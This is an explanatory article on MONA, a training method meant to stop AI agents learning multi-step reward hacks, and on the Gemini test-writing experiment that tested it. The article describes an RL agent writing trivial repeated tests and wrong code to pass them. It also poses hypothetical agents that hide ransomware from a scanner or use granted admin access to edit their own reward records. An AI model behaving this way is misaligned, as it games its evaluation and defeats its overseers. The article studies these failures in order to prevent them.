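# Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA) as a test of approval-directed AI

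## Approval-directed agents and the problem of multi-step reward hacking

Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA) is a reinforcement learning method designed to keep AI agents from learning long, undesired plans that earn high reward, even when overseers could not recognise those plans as undesired. It trains each action on its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how much the action will help later. The rewards that actually arrive later have no influence. The idea descends from alignment researcher Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal for approval-directed agents. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, formalised the proposal mathematically and tested it in experiments at Google DeepMind.

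### Reinforcement learning and reward hacking

In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. At each step, the agent is in some state, such as a position on a board or the text of a conversation so far. It takes an action, receives a reward, and moves to a new state. One run from start to finish is called an episode. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each state is its policy, and training adjusts the policy to increase the rewards.

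Ordinary RL does not train an action on that action's own reward alone. It uses the return, which adds up the present reward and the later ones:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the present action, r₂ the reward for the next, and so on to the end of the episode. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, can make distant rewards count for less. A chess program that earns 1 for a win and 0 for every earlier move would learn almost nothing from immediate rewards. The return also gives credit for the win to the moves that led to it, so over many games the policy develops something like planning without anyone programming it to plan.

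Someone has to specify the reward, however, and may get it wrong. Reward hacking occurs when an agent earns a high reward in a way that its designers would not want if they understood it. People do this too. If a call centre pays its staff for each call they close, some will hang up on difficult customers. A familiar case in AI is sycophancy. Developers train chatbots on people's ratings, and people tend to rate agreement highly, so the chatbots learn to tell users what they want to hear.

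Reward hacking arises from the gap between the observed reward, which drives training, and the intended reward, which would measure what the designers want. In chess the two are the same. In the computer game StarCraft, "winning" is still fairly clear, though most people would assume a limit on how many actions per minute a machine may take. For open-ended conversation or computer use, nobody knows how to write down the intended reward. Better training then makes the problem worse, because a stronger optimizer is more likely to find whatever the observed reward overlooks. Unlike an overfitted system, which fails to apply what it learned to new cases, a system that hacks its reward may generalize the wrong behavior perfectly.

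### Hacks of one step and of several

Farquhar and colleagues classify reward hacking by how many steps it needs. A step is one action, ending at a reward or a response from the environment. In a single-step reward hack, one undesired action earns a high reward by itself. In a multi-step reward hack, the agent gets a high return from an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps, none of which would have been enough alone.

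Suppose an agent must first write tests for a program and then write the program, and scores points when the program passes. Writing code that just looks up the expected answer to each test is a single-step hack. Writing easy tests so that poor code will pass them later is a multi-step hack, because the easy tests earn no extra points until the second step. Whether a hack counts as multi-step depends on how the designers define a step. If the agent submitted the tests and program together, the same hack would take a single step, and MONA would not protect against it.

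Multi-step hacks are harder to detect partly because there are so many possible sequences of actions. An agent with ten options at each of five steps has 100,000 possible sequences. Early steps can also corrupt the evidence the overseer uses to judge later ones, as when an agent pushes an obstacle in front of the camera that monitors its work. Worse, a long plan can lead to situations no person has encountered, where human judgement is least reliable.

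In *MONA: Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback*, the blog post that accompanied the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah also argue that single-step hacks are less dangerous. Designers can keep each step small enough to limit the damage one action does, whereas rewards for distant outcomes give an agent reason to seek things that help with almost any goal, such as money or influence. They label this claim, and the claim that single actions are easier to evaluate, as assumptions. The arguments are plausible, but they weaken as steps grow, and the paper concedes that a very long or consequential single step is also very hard to judge.

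Developers usually patch reward hacking by changing the reward so that it no longer favours the bad behaviour, but they can only do this if someone notices the behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent tasked with making money with a computer, which finds that it can do so by sending out ransomware. A basic scanner of outgoing code would probably catch this. But if the developers then trained the agent against the scanner with ordinary RL, it might learn to compress the malicious code so that the scanner missed it, and the patch would have made the behaviour harder to detect.

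AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, showed how far RL can go beyond expert judgement when it beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. In the second game it played Move 37, an unusual move whose odds Google DeepMind puts at 1 in 10,000. Top players thought it was a blunder and understood only after the game that it was brilliant. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, treats the move as the signal that such techniques were ready for real scientific problems, and much of RL's appeal is that it can surprise experts.

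Go, however, has a perfectly specified reward, so a win can show that a baffling move was good. Where the reward may be wrong, a baffling strategy with a high score could mean either that the agent found something good that people had missed or that it reached a situation where the reward no longer matches what anyone wants. An overseer may be unable to tell which. Research on scalable oversight tries to help overseers understand more strategies. MONA instead removes the training incentive to go beyond the strategies they already understand, which means giving up most moves like Move 37.

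### Christiano's proposal

In his 2014 essay *Approval directed agents*, Christiano observes that most thinking about AI safety assumed machines would have goals and asked how to make those goals agreeable. He describes an alternative in which a human, Hugh, oversees an agent, Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

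Under this rule, Hugh supplies the foresight about the world. He should rate one action above another when he expects it to have better consequences, and Arthur only needs to predict the ratings. In chess, an approval-directed Arthur plays the move that Hugh would think best, whereas a goal-directed Arthur would play the move that is actually best. Christiano accepts that this limits the quality of the decisions to the lesser of Arthur's ability and Hugh's.

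Hugh benefits from using Arthur instead of doing the work himself mainly because the rating is hypothetical. Hugh can oversee many Arthurs at once without rating most of their actions, and Arthur can predict what Hugh would conclude after far more thought than any real decision could justify. The ratings can also apply to very small decisions. If Hugh judges how a chess program explores possible moves, as well as the move it selects, the program may play much better than he does. An approval-directed agent can also help oversee a more capable successor, so that the overseer's abilities grow along with the agent's.

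Christiano also expected such agents to fail gracefully. If Hugh, the human overseer, is apathetic and rates actions superficially, Arthur, the agent, makes little effort, and someone soon notices. By contrast, an agent pursuing a slightly wrong goal would have reason to hide the mistake.

The ratings still need to account for risk as well as which action is best. In an example from the essay, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to all others, Arthur drives across, because crossing is very probably the best action. Hugh can prevent this by giving a low rating to any crossing that Arthur does not know to be safe, or by making the penalty for a wrong crossing much larger than the penalty for excessive caution.

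MONA differs from Christiano's 2014 proposal in what approval can depend on. Christiano lists hindsight among the resources Hugh might use, while MONA forbids outcome-dependent approval, which is approval based on what happened after the action. Christiano's rule also describes how a finished agent decides, whereas MONA is a way of training one. In his original essay, he doubted that a blind search over possible agents, testing only their behaviour, could produce approval-directed ones, though he later came to think it probably could.

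That doubt is related to whether anyone can build an intelligent approval-directed agent "without introducing goal-directed behavior internally", which Christiano called the most important question for follow-up work. To predict Hugh's ratings well, Arthur may have to plan his own thinking and pursue goals within it. Christiano answered that the internal decisions could be approval-directed too. The definition does not settle whether training would produce such an agent or a long-range planner that happens to please its overseer.

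### Process supervision

Researchers were already giving language models feedback on individual steps before MONA. Process supervision evaluates each step of a model's work, while outcome supervision evaluates only the final result. Ought, a research organisation that built AI tools for reasoning, argued in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022) that process supervision is safer because an agent cannot game an outcome measure that is not used to train it.

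The early experiments were about mathematics. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared a model that learned from correct final answers with one that learned to imitate worked human solutions. On grade-school problems, their final answers were wrong about equally often, 23.5% and 22.3% of the time. But among solutions with correct final answers, 19.8% of the answer-trained model's contained a reasoning error, compared with 11.4% of the imitation-trained model's. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) trained a scoring model on 800,000 human labels for single steps. When it picked the best of many attempts at harder problems, it chose a correct solution 78.2% of the time, clearly beating a scorer trained on final answers. The study deliberately did not use RL to train the model that wrote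 the solutions, so it does not show what an agent learns when it optimizes step rewards over time.

Ordinary RL adds step rewards together, so a later reward can reinforce an earlier step that the overseer rated lower than the alternative. For example, an agent might first choose how to measure its success and then do the work. With invented numbers, the overseer gives an honest measure a reward of 0.9 and a lax one 0.8, but the work then earns 0.6 under the honest measure and 1.0 under the lax one. With no discounting, the totals are 1.5 and 1.8, so ordinary RL teaches the agent to choose the lax measure even though the overseer rated that step lower. MONA leaves the later reward out when training the first step, so the comparison is 0.9 against 0.8 and the agent learns to choose the honest measure. If the overseer had rated both at 0.9, MONA's training would not favor either.

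Step rewards can also depend on outcomes in another way. Human labels are expensive, and *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of training methods, describes a cheaper substitute called Math-Shepherd, in which a model continues a partial solution many times and the latest step is scored by the fraction of continuations that reach the known answer. This has the form of process supervision, but MONA excludes it because the score comes from results. Step-level scorers also don't remove single-step hacks. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that models that optimize such scores directly can exploit systematic errors in the scorer without reasoning any better.

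### From the proposal to an experiment

One variant in the 2022 study by Uesato and colleagues already came close to MONA. It treated every reasoning step as a separate episode. The model produced 96 candidates for the next step, a scorer picked the best, and the model continued from there. The model was then trained to imitate the chosen steps. Uesato and colleagues also argued that if users rate single actions, training does not favour an action for changing users' later preferences, because the action gets no credit for the higher ratings that follow. The study could not test this argument because its arithmetic problems contain no users to manipulate and no sensors to block.

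Meanwhile, the idea spread through conversations and blog posts. Ought mainly credited Christiano and Jonathan Uesato for anything new in its essay. Holden Karnofsky, of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, learned the idea mainly from Christiano and explained it to the researcher Steven Byrnes. Byrnes wrote it up with considerable scepticism in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* (2023). His version includes the essential rule that a training signal may update only what the AI did since the previous step ended. He added the name MONA to the title in 2025.

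Rohin Shah, the senior author of the DeepMind paper, confirmed in the comments on the authors' post that the two ideas are the same. He recalled getting the idea from Christiano or his blog posts, and also from Uesato, who he was fairly sure got it from Christiano. The other authors got it from Shah or Uesato. Shah had forgotten Byrnes's post and came across it again the day after publication. He said the paper's contribution was to state the idea more rigorously, distinguish it from other things called process supervision, and show its benefits by experiment. He stressed that whether to give feedback on each step and whether to pass rewards backwards in time are largely separate choices, and that the paper is primarily about the second.

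That separation lets researchers test the training incentive by giving two agents identical feedback and letting later rewards influence earlier actions in only one of them. They can then score both agents with the intended reward, which is not used in training, to measure how well each does the real task and to detect hacks that the overseer missed. They can also test dependence on the overseer by adding errors to the approval, or letting it depend on outcomes, and seeing what the agent learns. Christiano's question about goals inside the agent is harder to test this way, because an agent with long-term aims of its own might behave well throughout the experiment.

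## How the method works and what can be proved about it

### Three training objectives

MONA differs from ordinary RL in its objective, the quantity that training tries to maximize for each action. Let t be the number of the current step, sₜ the state the agent is in, and aₜ the action it takes there. The reward for that action is r(sₜ, aₜ). When ordinary RL trains the action, it maximizes

r(sₜ, aₜ) + E[γr(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) + γ²r(sₜ₊₂, aₜ₊₂) + …]

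where the sum runs to the last step of the episode and γ is the discount on later rewards. The E stands for an expected value, an average over the different ways the episode could continue. The whole term after the plus sign is the value of the next state: the reward the agent can expect from there on under its current policy. RL gets its long plans from this term.

Purely myopic training drops the value and maximizes only

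r(sₜ, aₜ)

which is the same as setting γ to 0. If a chess program earned points for captures and learned this way, it would take a pawn even if that lost its queen on the next move. Myopic training does not rule out behaviour that stretches over many steps, however. Language models learn to predict only the next fragment of text, yet they write coherent paragraphs, because people who plan ahead wrote the text they learned from.

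MONA keeps the one-step objective and adds approval to it:

rᴵ(sₜ, aₜ) + rᴬ(sₜ, aₜ)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's approval. In their blog post, Farquhar and colleagues distinguish two kinds of foresight. Foresight via optimization comes from the value term in ordinary RL, and foresight via reward comes from a judge who thinks ahead when scoring an action. Ordinary RL can use both, while MONA relies only on the judge's foresight. Designers can score rᴵ and rᴬ together, as in the paper's language-model experiments, where the agent gets one score per step that stands for their sum.

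Approval in this formula depends only on the current state and action, but that doesn't stop the overseer from basing it on outcomes. Someone could run the episode onward from sₜ after aₜ thousands of times and average the results, and that average would also be a function of sₜ and aₜ alone. The ban on outcome-dependent approval is therefore a separate rule about how the overseer arrives at the approval value.

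### Cutting episodes into single steps

Farquhar and colleagues trained most of their agents with policy-gradient algorithms. An algorithm of this kind lets the agent act, compares the result of each action with the usual result, and makes the actions that did better than usual more likely. MONA adds some processing between the acting and the update:

1. The agent plays whole episodes, and the program stores every state, action and reward.
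2. The program cuts each stored episode into separate episodes of one step.
3. It adds the overseer's approval to the reward for each step, unless the reward already includes it.
4. It runs the usual policy-gradient update on the one-step episodes.

The agent still has to complete whole episodes in training, because its early actions determine what it faces later. For example, it can only practise writing code against its own tests once it has written some. The cut changes only which rewards count towards which actions. Many policy-gradient algorithms also train a second network to predict the return, as a baseline to compare the actual return with. After the cut, this network predicts only the current step's reward, so later rewards cannot affect the training of earlier actions through its predictions.

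*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) rebuilds the public code for the original MONA paper's gridworld, a small game on a board of squares. The new version runs four copies of the game in parallel and then sorts the record into short episodes, so it includes a test that every reward stays with its own time step. If the rewards shifted by one step, each action would receive credit for what came after it, which MONA is meant to prevent.

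### An invented example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an episode has two steps and no discounting. The agent first chooses action A or action B, and each earns 0.1 immediately. A makes possible a trick that the overseer doesn't know about, which earns 1.0 on the second step. B leads to honest work that earns 0.7 on the second step. Judging the first action by itself, the overseer expects A to lead to a later reward of 0.4 and B to lead to 0.7.

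| Training method | Total for A | Total for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1 | 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8 | A |
| Purely myopic training | 0.1 | 0.1 | Indifferent |
| MONA | 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5 | 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8 | B |
| MONA with approval copied from the outcome | 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1 | 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8 | A |

Suppose the agent picks A half the time and already uses the trick whenever it can. Under ordinary RL, its average return is 0.95. A is 0.15 above that average and B is 0.15 below, so the update makes A more likely. Under MONA, the average is 0.65. A is now 0.15 below the average and B is 0.15 above, so the same update rule makes B more likely.

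The overseer only has to think that B is the better start, even if it never discovers the trick. Overrating both actions by the same amount would not change the choice, which depends only on the difference between their ratings. MONA chooses B until the overseer's estimate for A exceeds 0.7.

If the overseer expected 0.8 from A, an agent trained with MONA would choose A by 0.9 to 0.8 and then use the trick. MONA trains the second action on its own reward, so an agent that often reaches the state after A will learn to collect the 1.0 there. MONA prevents this only by not rewarding the agent for reaching that state.

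If the overseer instead waits for the outcome and gives the observed reward as its approval, 1.0 after A and 0.7 after B, the totals are the same as in ordinary RL. A again scores higher, even though training still optimizes only one step ahead. Many other sources of approval, such as simulations and prediction markets, fall between an unaided forecast and a copy of the outcome.

### What the agent has an incentive to control

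Farquhar and colleagues generalize this reasoning with causal influence diagrams, which represent a decision problem as nodes and arrows. In *Agent Incentives* (2021), Everitt, Carey and colleagues worked out how to read an agent's incentives from such a diagram. A decision node marks the agent's choice, utility nodes mark the quantities it tries to maximize, and structure nodes mark everything else. An arrow from one node to another means the first directly affects the second, and an arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. The arrows never form a loop, and none leaves a utility node.

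Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends posts to maximize clicks. The choice of post affects clicks both directly and by changing the user's opinions. The designers want posts that suit the user, but they don't want the system to push users towards polarized opinions to make their clicks more predictable. To find out whether the system has a reason to do this, Everitt and colleagues consider a hypothetical case in which the post stays the same but the user has the opinion that a different post would have produced. If the expected number of clicks changes, the system's choice affects its utility through the user's opinion, which they call an instrumental control incentive.

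For problems with a single decision, they prove that a diagram allows a control incentive on a variable exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision, through the variable, to a utility. Suppose the designers instead rewarded the recommender for the clicks predicted from the user's original opinion. The system could still change the user's opinion, but no arrow would lead from the changed opinion to the reward, so the control incentive would be gone. Farquhar and colleagues regard the recommender example as a special case of MONA with approval but no reward from the environment.

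Their Theorem 3.1 applies the same test to a single action in a longer episode. An ordinary RL agent has a control incentive on every state and reward from that action to the end of the episode. A MONA agent has one on the state that immediately follows the action, on the immediate reward and on the approval, but on no later state or reward. (The diagrams in the paper give this next state the same number as the action that produces it, whereas the objectives give that number to the state in which the agent acts.)

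The proof follows the arrows in the diagram from an action to the utilities it can affect. In ordinary RL, the action affects the next state and, through it, every later state. Each state affects a reward that counts as utility, so every later state lies on a path from the action to a utility. In MONA, the action has paths through the next state to the immediate reward and to the approval. It still affects later states, but neither the later rewards nor anything that follows from them counts as utility for this action, so no path through those later states reaches a utility.

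The theorem's result for MONA is stronger than its result for ordinary RL. MONA's diagram has no path to the later reward, so no environment that fits the diagram can produce the incentive. Ordinary RL's diagram has a path, so some choices of numbers produce the incentive, but not necessarily all. For instance, if the second step in the example gave a reward of 0.7 after either action, an ordinary RL agent would gain nothing by using the path.

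*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) connects these diagrams to intention. Under its definition, an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if the outcome helps it achieve utility. The paper proves that the same tests on a diagram identify both intention and control incentives. An agent that perfectly optimized the MONA objective would still bring about distant outcomes, but by this definition it would not intend them. Its overseer might intend them, having approved the action for the sake of those outcomes.

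The incentive to influence approval is a more serious problem. An agent can score well by choosing a useful action or by making a useless one look good, for example with a persuasive but misleading explanation. The second strategy is single-step reward hacking, which MONA does not prevent. MONA removes only the incentive to use one action to win better ratings for later ones.

The theorem also depends on how well the diagram matches the training. If the overseer sees what an action led to before giving approval, the diagram needs an arrow from later states to the approval. That arrow completes a path, so the agent again has an incentive to control those states.

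The diagram is also limited because it contains only one decision. Everitt and colleagues note that longer problems can fit this framework if the analyst fixes a policy for the later decisions and treats them as part of the environment. In a neural network, though, the same weights choose every action, so an update that teaches the agent a trick on the second step could also change what it does on the first. The diagram does not represent this. Finally, "utility" here means the training objective, and a network could acquire long-term goals that are not part of that objective.

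### How well a myopic agent can perform

Two further theorems show that an agent that learns only from the current step can be weak or strong, depending on the approval. Both compare policies in a base environment, which has the same states and actions but only the immediate reward rᴵ. A policy is optimal there if no other policy has a higher expected return from any state.

In Theorem C.3, Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA produces an optimal policy if approval is ideal, meaning that the approval of an action equals the value of the next state under an optimal policy. The immediate reward plus the ideal approval is then the highest total return the agent can expect once it has taken the action. An agent that always picks the action with the highest such total gives up no expected return, so its policy is optimal. This is a standard argument in RL, known as the Bellman optimality criterion.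 The agent does not have to plan ahead, because the approval already accounts for future rewards.

Theorem C.4 replaces the optimal policy with that of an expert who may make mistakes. The approval of an action is now the return the expert would earn, on average, from the next state. MONA's policy then does at least as well as the expert's from every state.

Suppose the agent chooses one action and the expert then takes over for the rest of the episode. The expected return is at least as high as if the expert had chosen every action, because the agent picks the option with the highest total and the expert's own choice was among the options. For the same reason, the expected return cannot fall if the agent also chooses the next action before handing over. Repeating this step to the end of the episode replaces the expert completely without lowering the expected return at any point.

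A perfect imitator would only match the expert. Farquhar and colleagues describe imitation as a zero-step improvement and MONA as a one-step improvement, and argue on this basis that MONA could produce superhuman agents. A chess agent trained on approval that reflected a grandmaster's average result from every position could correct each move that left the grandmaster worse off than some alternative. But Theorem C.3 requires those averages to be exact, and a grandmaster's opinion of a position is only an estimate of them. An agent that follows wrong estimates may do worse than the grandmaster. The paper fairly calls the theorem an "existence proof". It shows that one-step training doesn't prevent an agent from surpassing the expert if the feedback is good enough, but it doesn't show how to get such feedback.

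A more serious problem is that both theorems measure success by the observed reward, so if that reward is flawed, "ideal" approval has the same flaw. In the invented example, the optimal policy uses the trick after A, so the value of the next state, and therefore the ideal approval of A, is 1.0. MONA then chooses A and performs the hack. This happens even if nobody runs the episode forward, because a perfect forecast of the observed reward equals the observed reward.

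The agent's protection comes from a difference between the overseer's judgement and the observed reward. If the reward is wrong, the overseer has to approve of actions according to what the designers want. Theorem C.3 does not describe such an overseer, but the gridworld experiments use one. Farquhar and colleagues computed perfect approval from a policy that was optimal for the intended reward, and gave the agent this approval together with the flawed reward.

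Approval based on an expert is somewhat safer. If the expert would work honestly after A and earn 0.4, then the approval of A is 0.4 and MONA chooses B, even though that approval is calculated from the flawed reward. This fails if the expert is likely to use the trick by accident, since the trick then raises the average reward the expert earns after A. The immediate reward can also be wrong, so the agent may earn more observed reward than the expert while doing less of what the designers wanted.

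### Longer optimization horizons

Training can also count the rewards for a few steps ahead. Let h be the optimization horizon, the number of steps whose rewards influence the training of an action, including the current one. The objective is then

E[rᴵ(sₜ, aₜ) + γrᴵ(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) + … + γʰ⁻¹rᴵ(sₜ₊ₕ₋₁, aₜ₊ₕ₋₁) + rᴬ(sₜ₊ₕ₋₁, aₜ₊ₕ₋₁)]

The agent learns from the actual rewards for h steps, and the overseer's approval of the last action replaces all later rewards. With h = 1, this is MONA. If h covers the whole episode, the overseer has nothing left to forecast, and the objective is the same as in ordinary RL.

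The formula above is the paper's, with the indices shifted to match its text. The paper calls the horizon M, and its text treats M = 1 as MONA. But its formula adds up the M + 1 rewards from step i to step i + M and takes the approval from the next step. Setting M to 1 would therefore count two rewards, and setting it to 0 would combine the reward for the current action with approval of the next one. Heath also counts from 1, but his formula adds up approval at every step within the horizon.

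The gridworld program does much the same. It uses value iteration, a method for environments small enough that a table can list every state. The program starts with a value of zero for every state and then repeats the update

V(s) ← max over a of E[r(s, a) + V(s′)]

where s′ is the state that follows. After one update, the table accounts for rewards one step ahead, and each further update adds another step. One update therefore gives MONA, and as many updates as the episode has steps give ordinary RL. Because the program adds approval to the reward before it starts, a longer horizon counts part of the future twice, first in the overseer's forecast and then as reward.

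A fixed horizon of three steps counts the next three rewards and gives later ones no direct weight, whereas a discount only shrinks them. With γ = 0.5, a reward ten steps away still counts for about a thousandth of its size, so a large enough reward could affect the agent's behaviour.

Rewards beyond the horizon h can still affect an action indirectly when h is greater than 1. Take h = 2 in an episode of three steps. Training on the first action counts rewards only through the second step. But training on the second action also counts the third reward, so the agent may learn to accept a lower second reward for a higher third one. The first action then adapts to behaviour that the third reward has shaped. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be more benign than optimizing for the whole episode directly, but they say the effects are hard to predict. Theorem 3.1 covers only the one-step case.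 With h = 2, there is a path from an action to the next step's reward, so the agent has an incentive to set up any hack that raises the reward by then.

### Why there is no guarantee

In the gridworld results, each extra step of horizon roughly tends to improve performance and reduce safety, but Farquhar and colleagues show that this pattern doesn't hold in general. In their three-step example, the agent makes only one real choice, up or down, and everything after that follows automatically. An agent with a one-step horizon goes up and ends with a return of 91, while an agent with a two-step horizon goes down and ends with −91.

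Lengthening the optimization horizon can lower the return if the horizon is still shorter than the episode. Suppose an agent chooses between an upper path with rewards of 1, −10 and 100 and a lower path with rewards of −1, 10 and −100. If it optimizes over one step, it chooses the upper path, which gives 1 rather than −1. Over two steps, it chooses the lower path, which gives 9 rather than −9. Over all three steps, it chooses the upper path again, which gives 91 rather than −91. Perfect optimization over the whole episode always gives the highest return.

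The same kind of luck can produce a reward hack. An agent may take the first step of a long hack because that step looks good for some other reason, and end up close enough to the reward to learn the rest. Suppose an agent asks for administrator access to a company's computers because this will speed up its work, and the overseer approves the request. Much later, the agent finds that the access lets it edit the records that determine its reward. Under MONA, the reward from this edit does not reinforce the earlier request, but the edit is now a single action with a high reward, so training will reinforce it.

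For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues do not claim to have proved that MONA prevents multi-step reward hacking, even with perfect optimization. They argue that hacks found by accident are much less dangerous than hacks found by search, because long plans that look good but turn out badly are rare, and an agent is unlikely to find one without searching for it. This argument is persuasive for a hack with many unusual steps, but less so for obtaining the administrator's password, because access, money and information are also useful for honest work, and an overseer will often have good reason to approve of an agent acquiring them.

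## The programming experiment with a language model

The theorems describe agents that optimize perfectly, which neural networks do not. To see how training affects a real language model, Farquhar and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024, write programs and the tests used to evaluate them. They call the task Test-driven Development, after the practice of writing tests before code. It represents work in which overseers can assess only part of the result and rely on the agent to help evaluate the rest.

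### The task and its rewards

In the first step of each episode, the model reads a short Python problem, such as deciding from three side lengths whether a triangle is isosceles, and writes ten unit tests. A unit test runs a program on one input and checks for the expected output. In the second step, the model sees the problem again, along with its tests, and writes the program.

A frozen copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash oversees the first step. It gives a test 1 point if the input is valid and the expected output is correct, 0.3 if only one of these holds, and 0 if neither does. The average across tests is the score for test quality. The overseer's instructions do not mention coverage, meaning how much of the problem the tests check, so ten copies of one correct test can earn full marks. The agent also gets up to 1 point for writing the right number of tests. The training program multiplies the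 total by 0.1, which makes it small compared with the reward for code.

The code reward is the fraction of the agent's own tests that the program passes, minus 0.002 for each character of code. The paper describes this length penalty as small, but it is between 0.2 and 1.0 for typical answers, while passing all ten tests adds only 1. Cutting 50 characters raises the reward as much as passing one more test.

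The problems come from Mostly Basic Python Problems, a public collection in which the team found many incorrect tests and some questions that expert programmers could not interpret. A larger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, rewrote the problems, proposed test inputs and produced 20 solutions to each. The team grouped solutions that passed and failed the same tests, and kept a problem only if its largest group exceeded the next largest by at least half of all the solutions. The final set, which includes further problems that Gemini invented, has 1,149 problems, 649 for training and 500 for evaluation.

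Each problem has its own ten to twenty tests, which determine the intended reward and are not used in the training reward. A model did most of the work on these tests too, so some may be wrong, but the same tests are used for both training methods.

Farquhar and colleagues trained ten agents with each method, varying the order of the problems and the random sampling of text. All the agents received the same rewards. Leaving aside any discount, ordinary RL trains the test-writing step to maximize

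0.1 × test reward + code reward

while MONA trains it to maximize only

0.1 × test reward

Both methods maximize the code reward in the second step, so they differ only in whether that reward is also used to train test writing. The test reward serves as MONA's approval, because tests matter here only for helping to produce good code, and the overseer rates them before that code exists.

### What the agents learned

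Ordinary RL reached a higher observed reward than MONA, but MONA produced code that did better on the held-out tests. Choosing between the two models by observed reward alone would therefore have selected the one that wrote worse code.

The transcripts show how the two methods diverged. At the start, the agents' tests were mostly correct but somewhat narrow, and their code contained obvious mistakes, such as returning the larger of two numbers when asked for the smaller. After 300 to 400 updates to the model during training, both methods had improved the code.

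By then the two agents' tests already differed. One problem asked for a program that capitalizes the first and last letters of every word. The ordinary RL agent solved it, but apart from an empty string, its tests contained only single words. The MONA agent also tested whole sentences, single letters and a string containing only a space. Both agents made mistakes in their tests. For example, one of the ordinary RL agent's tests listed "Pandas" as the expected output instead of "PandaS". Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the narrower tests may have been an early sign of reward hacking, before it was clear in the training curves. That is plausible, but one pair of transcripts is weak evidence.

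After about 500 training steps, the ordinary RL agent typically wrote one trivial test ten times, followed by incorrect code that passed it. For a problem about sorting a list of numbers, all ten tests used the list [1, 2, 3, 4, 5], which is already in order. The program was `return A`, which returns its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote `sorted(A)`, which solves the problem. Later in training, the ordinary RL agent settled on an even simpler strategy of repeating one test ten times and writing a program that returned a constant.

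The MONA agent kept improving throughout training and made far fewer mistakes after about 500 steps. Farquhar and colleagues confirmed that agents under both methods tried hacks of this kind during training, so MONA's success does not come from failing to discover them.

### Why MONA's tests stayed useful

An invented case based on the sorting problem shows how the rewards work. One agent writes ten varied tests, gets the expected output of one wrong, and then writes `return sorted(A)`, which fails that test. Another agent repeats the easy test ten times and writes `return A`, which is eight characters shorter.

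| | Varied tests, one faulty | One easy test, ten times |
|---|---|---|
| Test reward, after multiplying by 0.1 | 0.193 | 0.200 |
| Fraction of tests passed | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Penalty for the eight extra characters | −0.016 | 0 |
| Total that trains the tests in ordinary RL | 1.077 | 1.200 |
| Total that trains the tests in MONA | 0.193 | 0.200 |

Ordinary RL favours the easy tests by 0.123, and nearly all of this advantage comes from the code reward. The main reason is that the code is certain to pass the easy tests; its shorter length matters less. The length penalty contributes only 0.016 on this problem, although Farquhar and colleagues think it probably made the behaviour especially strong. It would contribute much more on problems that need longer programs.

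MONA removes the code reward from the comparison, but the easy tests still earn slightly more reward in this case, by 0.007. If both sets of tests had been entirely correct, their rewards would have been equal. The overseer never rewards coverage, and an ambitious test is more likely to contain a mistake than a trivial one. MONA therefore removes the main reason to write weak tests but gives the agent no reason to write thorough ones. The agent's varied tests probably came from habits Gemini had before this training.

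Other work on training models to write tests suggests that such habits may not last. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Code-A1*, trained one model to write code and another to write tests for it. They normally rewarded the test writer for both writing valid tests and exposing faults. When they rewarded validity alone, it converged on trivial tests. Later rewards cannot explain this result, because the test writer was a separate model and gained nothing when the code passed. It also could not earn credit for duplicate tests, whereas MONA's overseer has no rule against them. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly warns that rewarding tests simply because correct code passes them encourages trivial or overly permissive ones.

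Writing trivial tests can therefore also be a single-step hack of the overseer's rating, which MONA does not prevent. Training in the MONA experiment may have been too short, or the difference in reward too small, for this hack to appear. A model more prone to writing trivial tests at the start of training might have written poor tests under both methods.

Rating coverage as well would be the obvious remedy, and a few lines of code would catch ten identical tests. Farquhar and colleagues deliberately left coverage out to represent things a real overseer fails to check. Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by rewarding tests that the code fails, but they need a correct solution to every training problem to know whether a test is fair. An overseer of difficult open-ended work would often lack such a solution.

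### The "bad programmer" prompt

Gemini had already received so much training in programming that RL on these problems could hardly improve it. To make room for improvement, Farquhar and colleagues told the model in both steps that it was a "bad programmer" and should write an "incorrect solution". Without this prompt, the agent trained with ordinary RL still learned the hack, and the MONA agent still avoided it but learned nothing new.

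The safety result therefore does not depend on the prompt, but the improvement in MONA's programming does. Some of that improvement may have come from learning to ignore an instruction to do badly. The experiment shows that MONA can bring out an ability the model already had, despite a prompt that discourages it, which is weaker evidence than teaching a new ability would be. Farquhar and colleagues also believe that the prompt affects exploration and learning in subtle ways, because earlier training did less to shape how the model behaves when it plays a bad programmer.

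The prompt also made the overseer stronger than the agent, since the copy of Gemini that rated the tests was not told to perform badly. In the discussion under their blog post, Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this, but expect that a powerful model without much specialized training in programming would improve in the same way even with an overseer of equal strength. They argue that the overseer's job is easy because it only has to decide whether each test is valid and correct. This is reasonable for short Python exercises, but the experiment did not test it.

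In early versions of the task, the model had very little tendency to hack its reward, and both methods learned safe behaviour. The team had to work to make the hack appear and to make it easy to observe. This is a sensible way to study a failure that would otherwise be rare, much as medical researchers breed mice with a particular disease. But the experiment provides little evidence of how often ordinary RL would produce such hacks in tasks not designed to elicit them.

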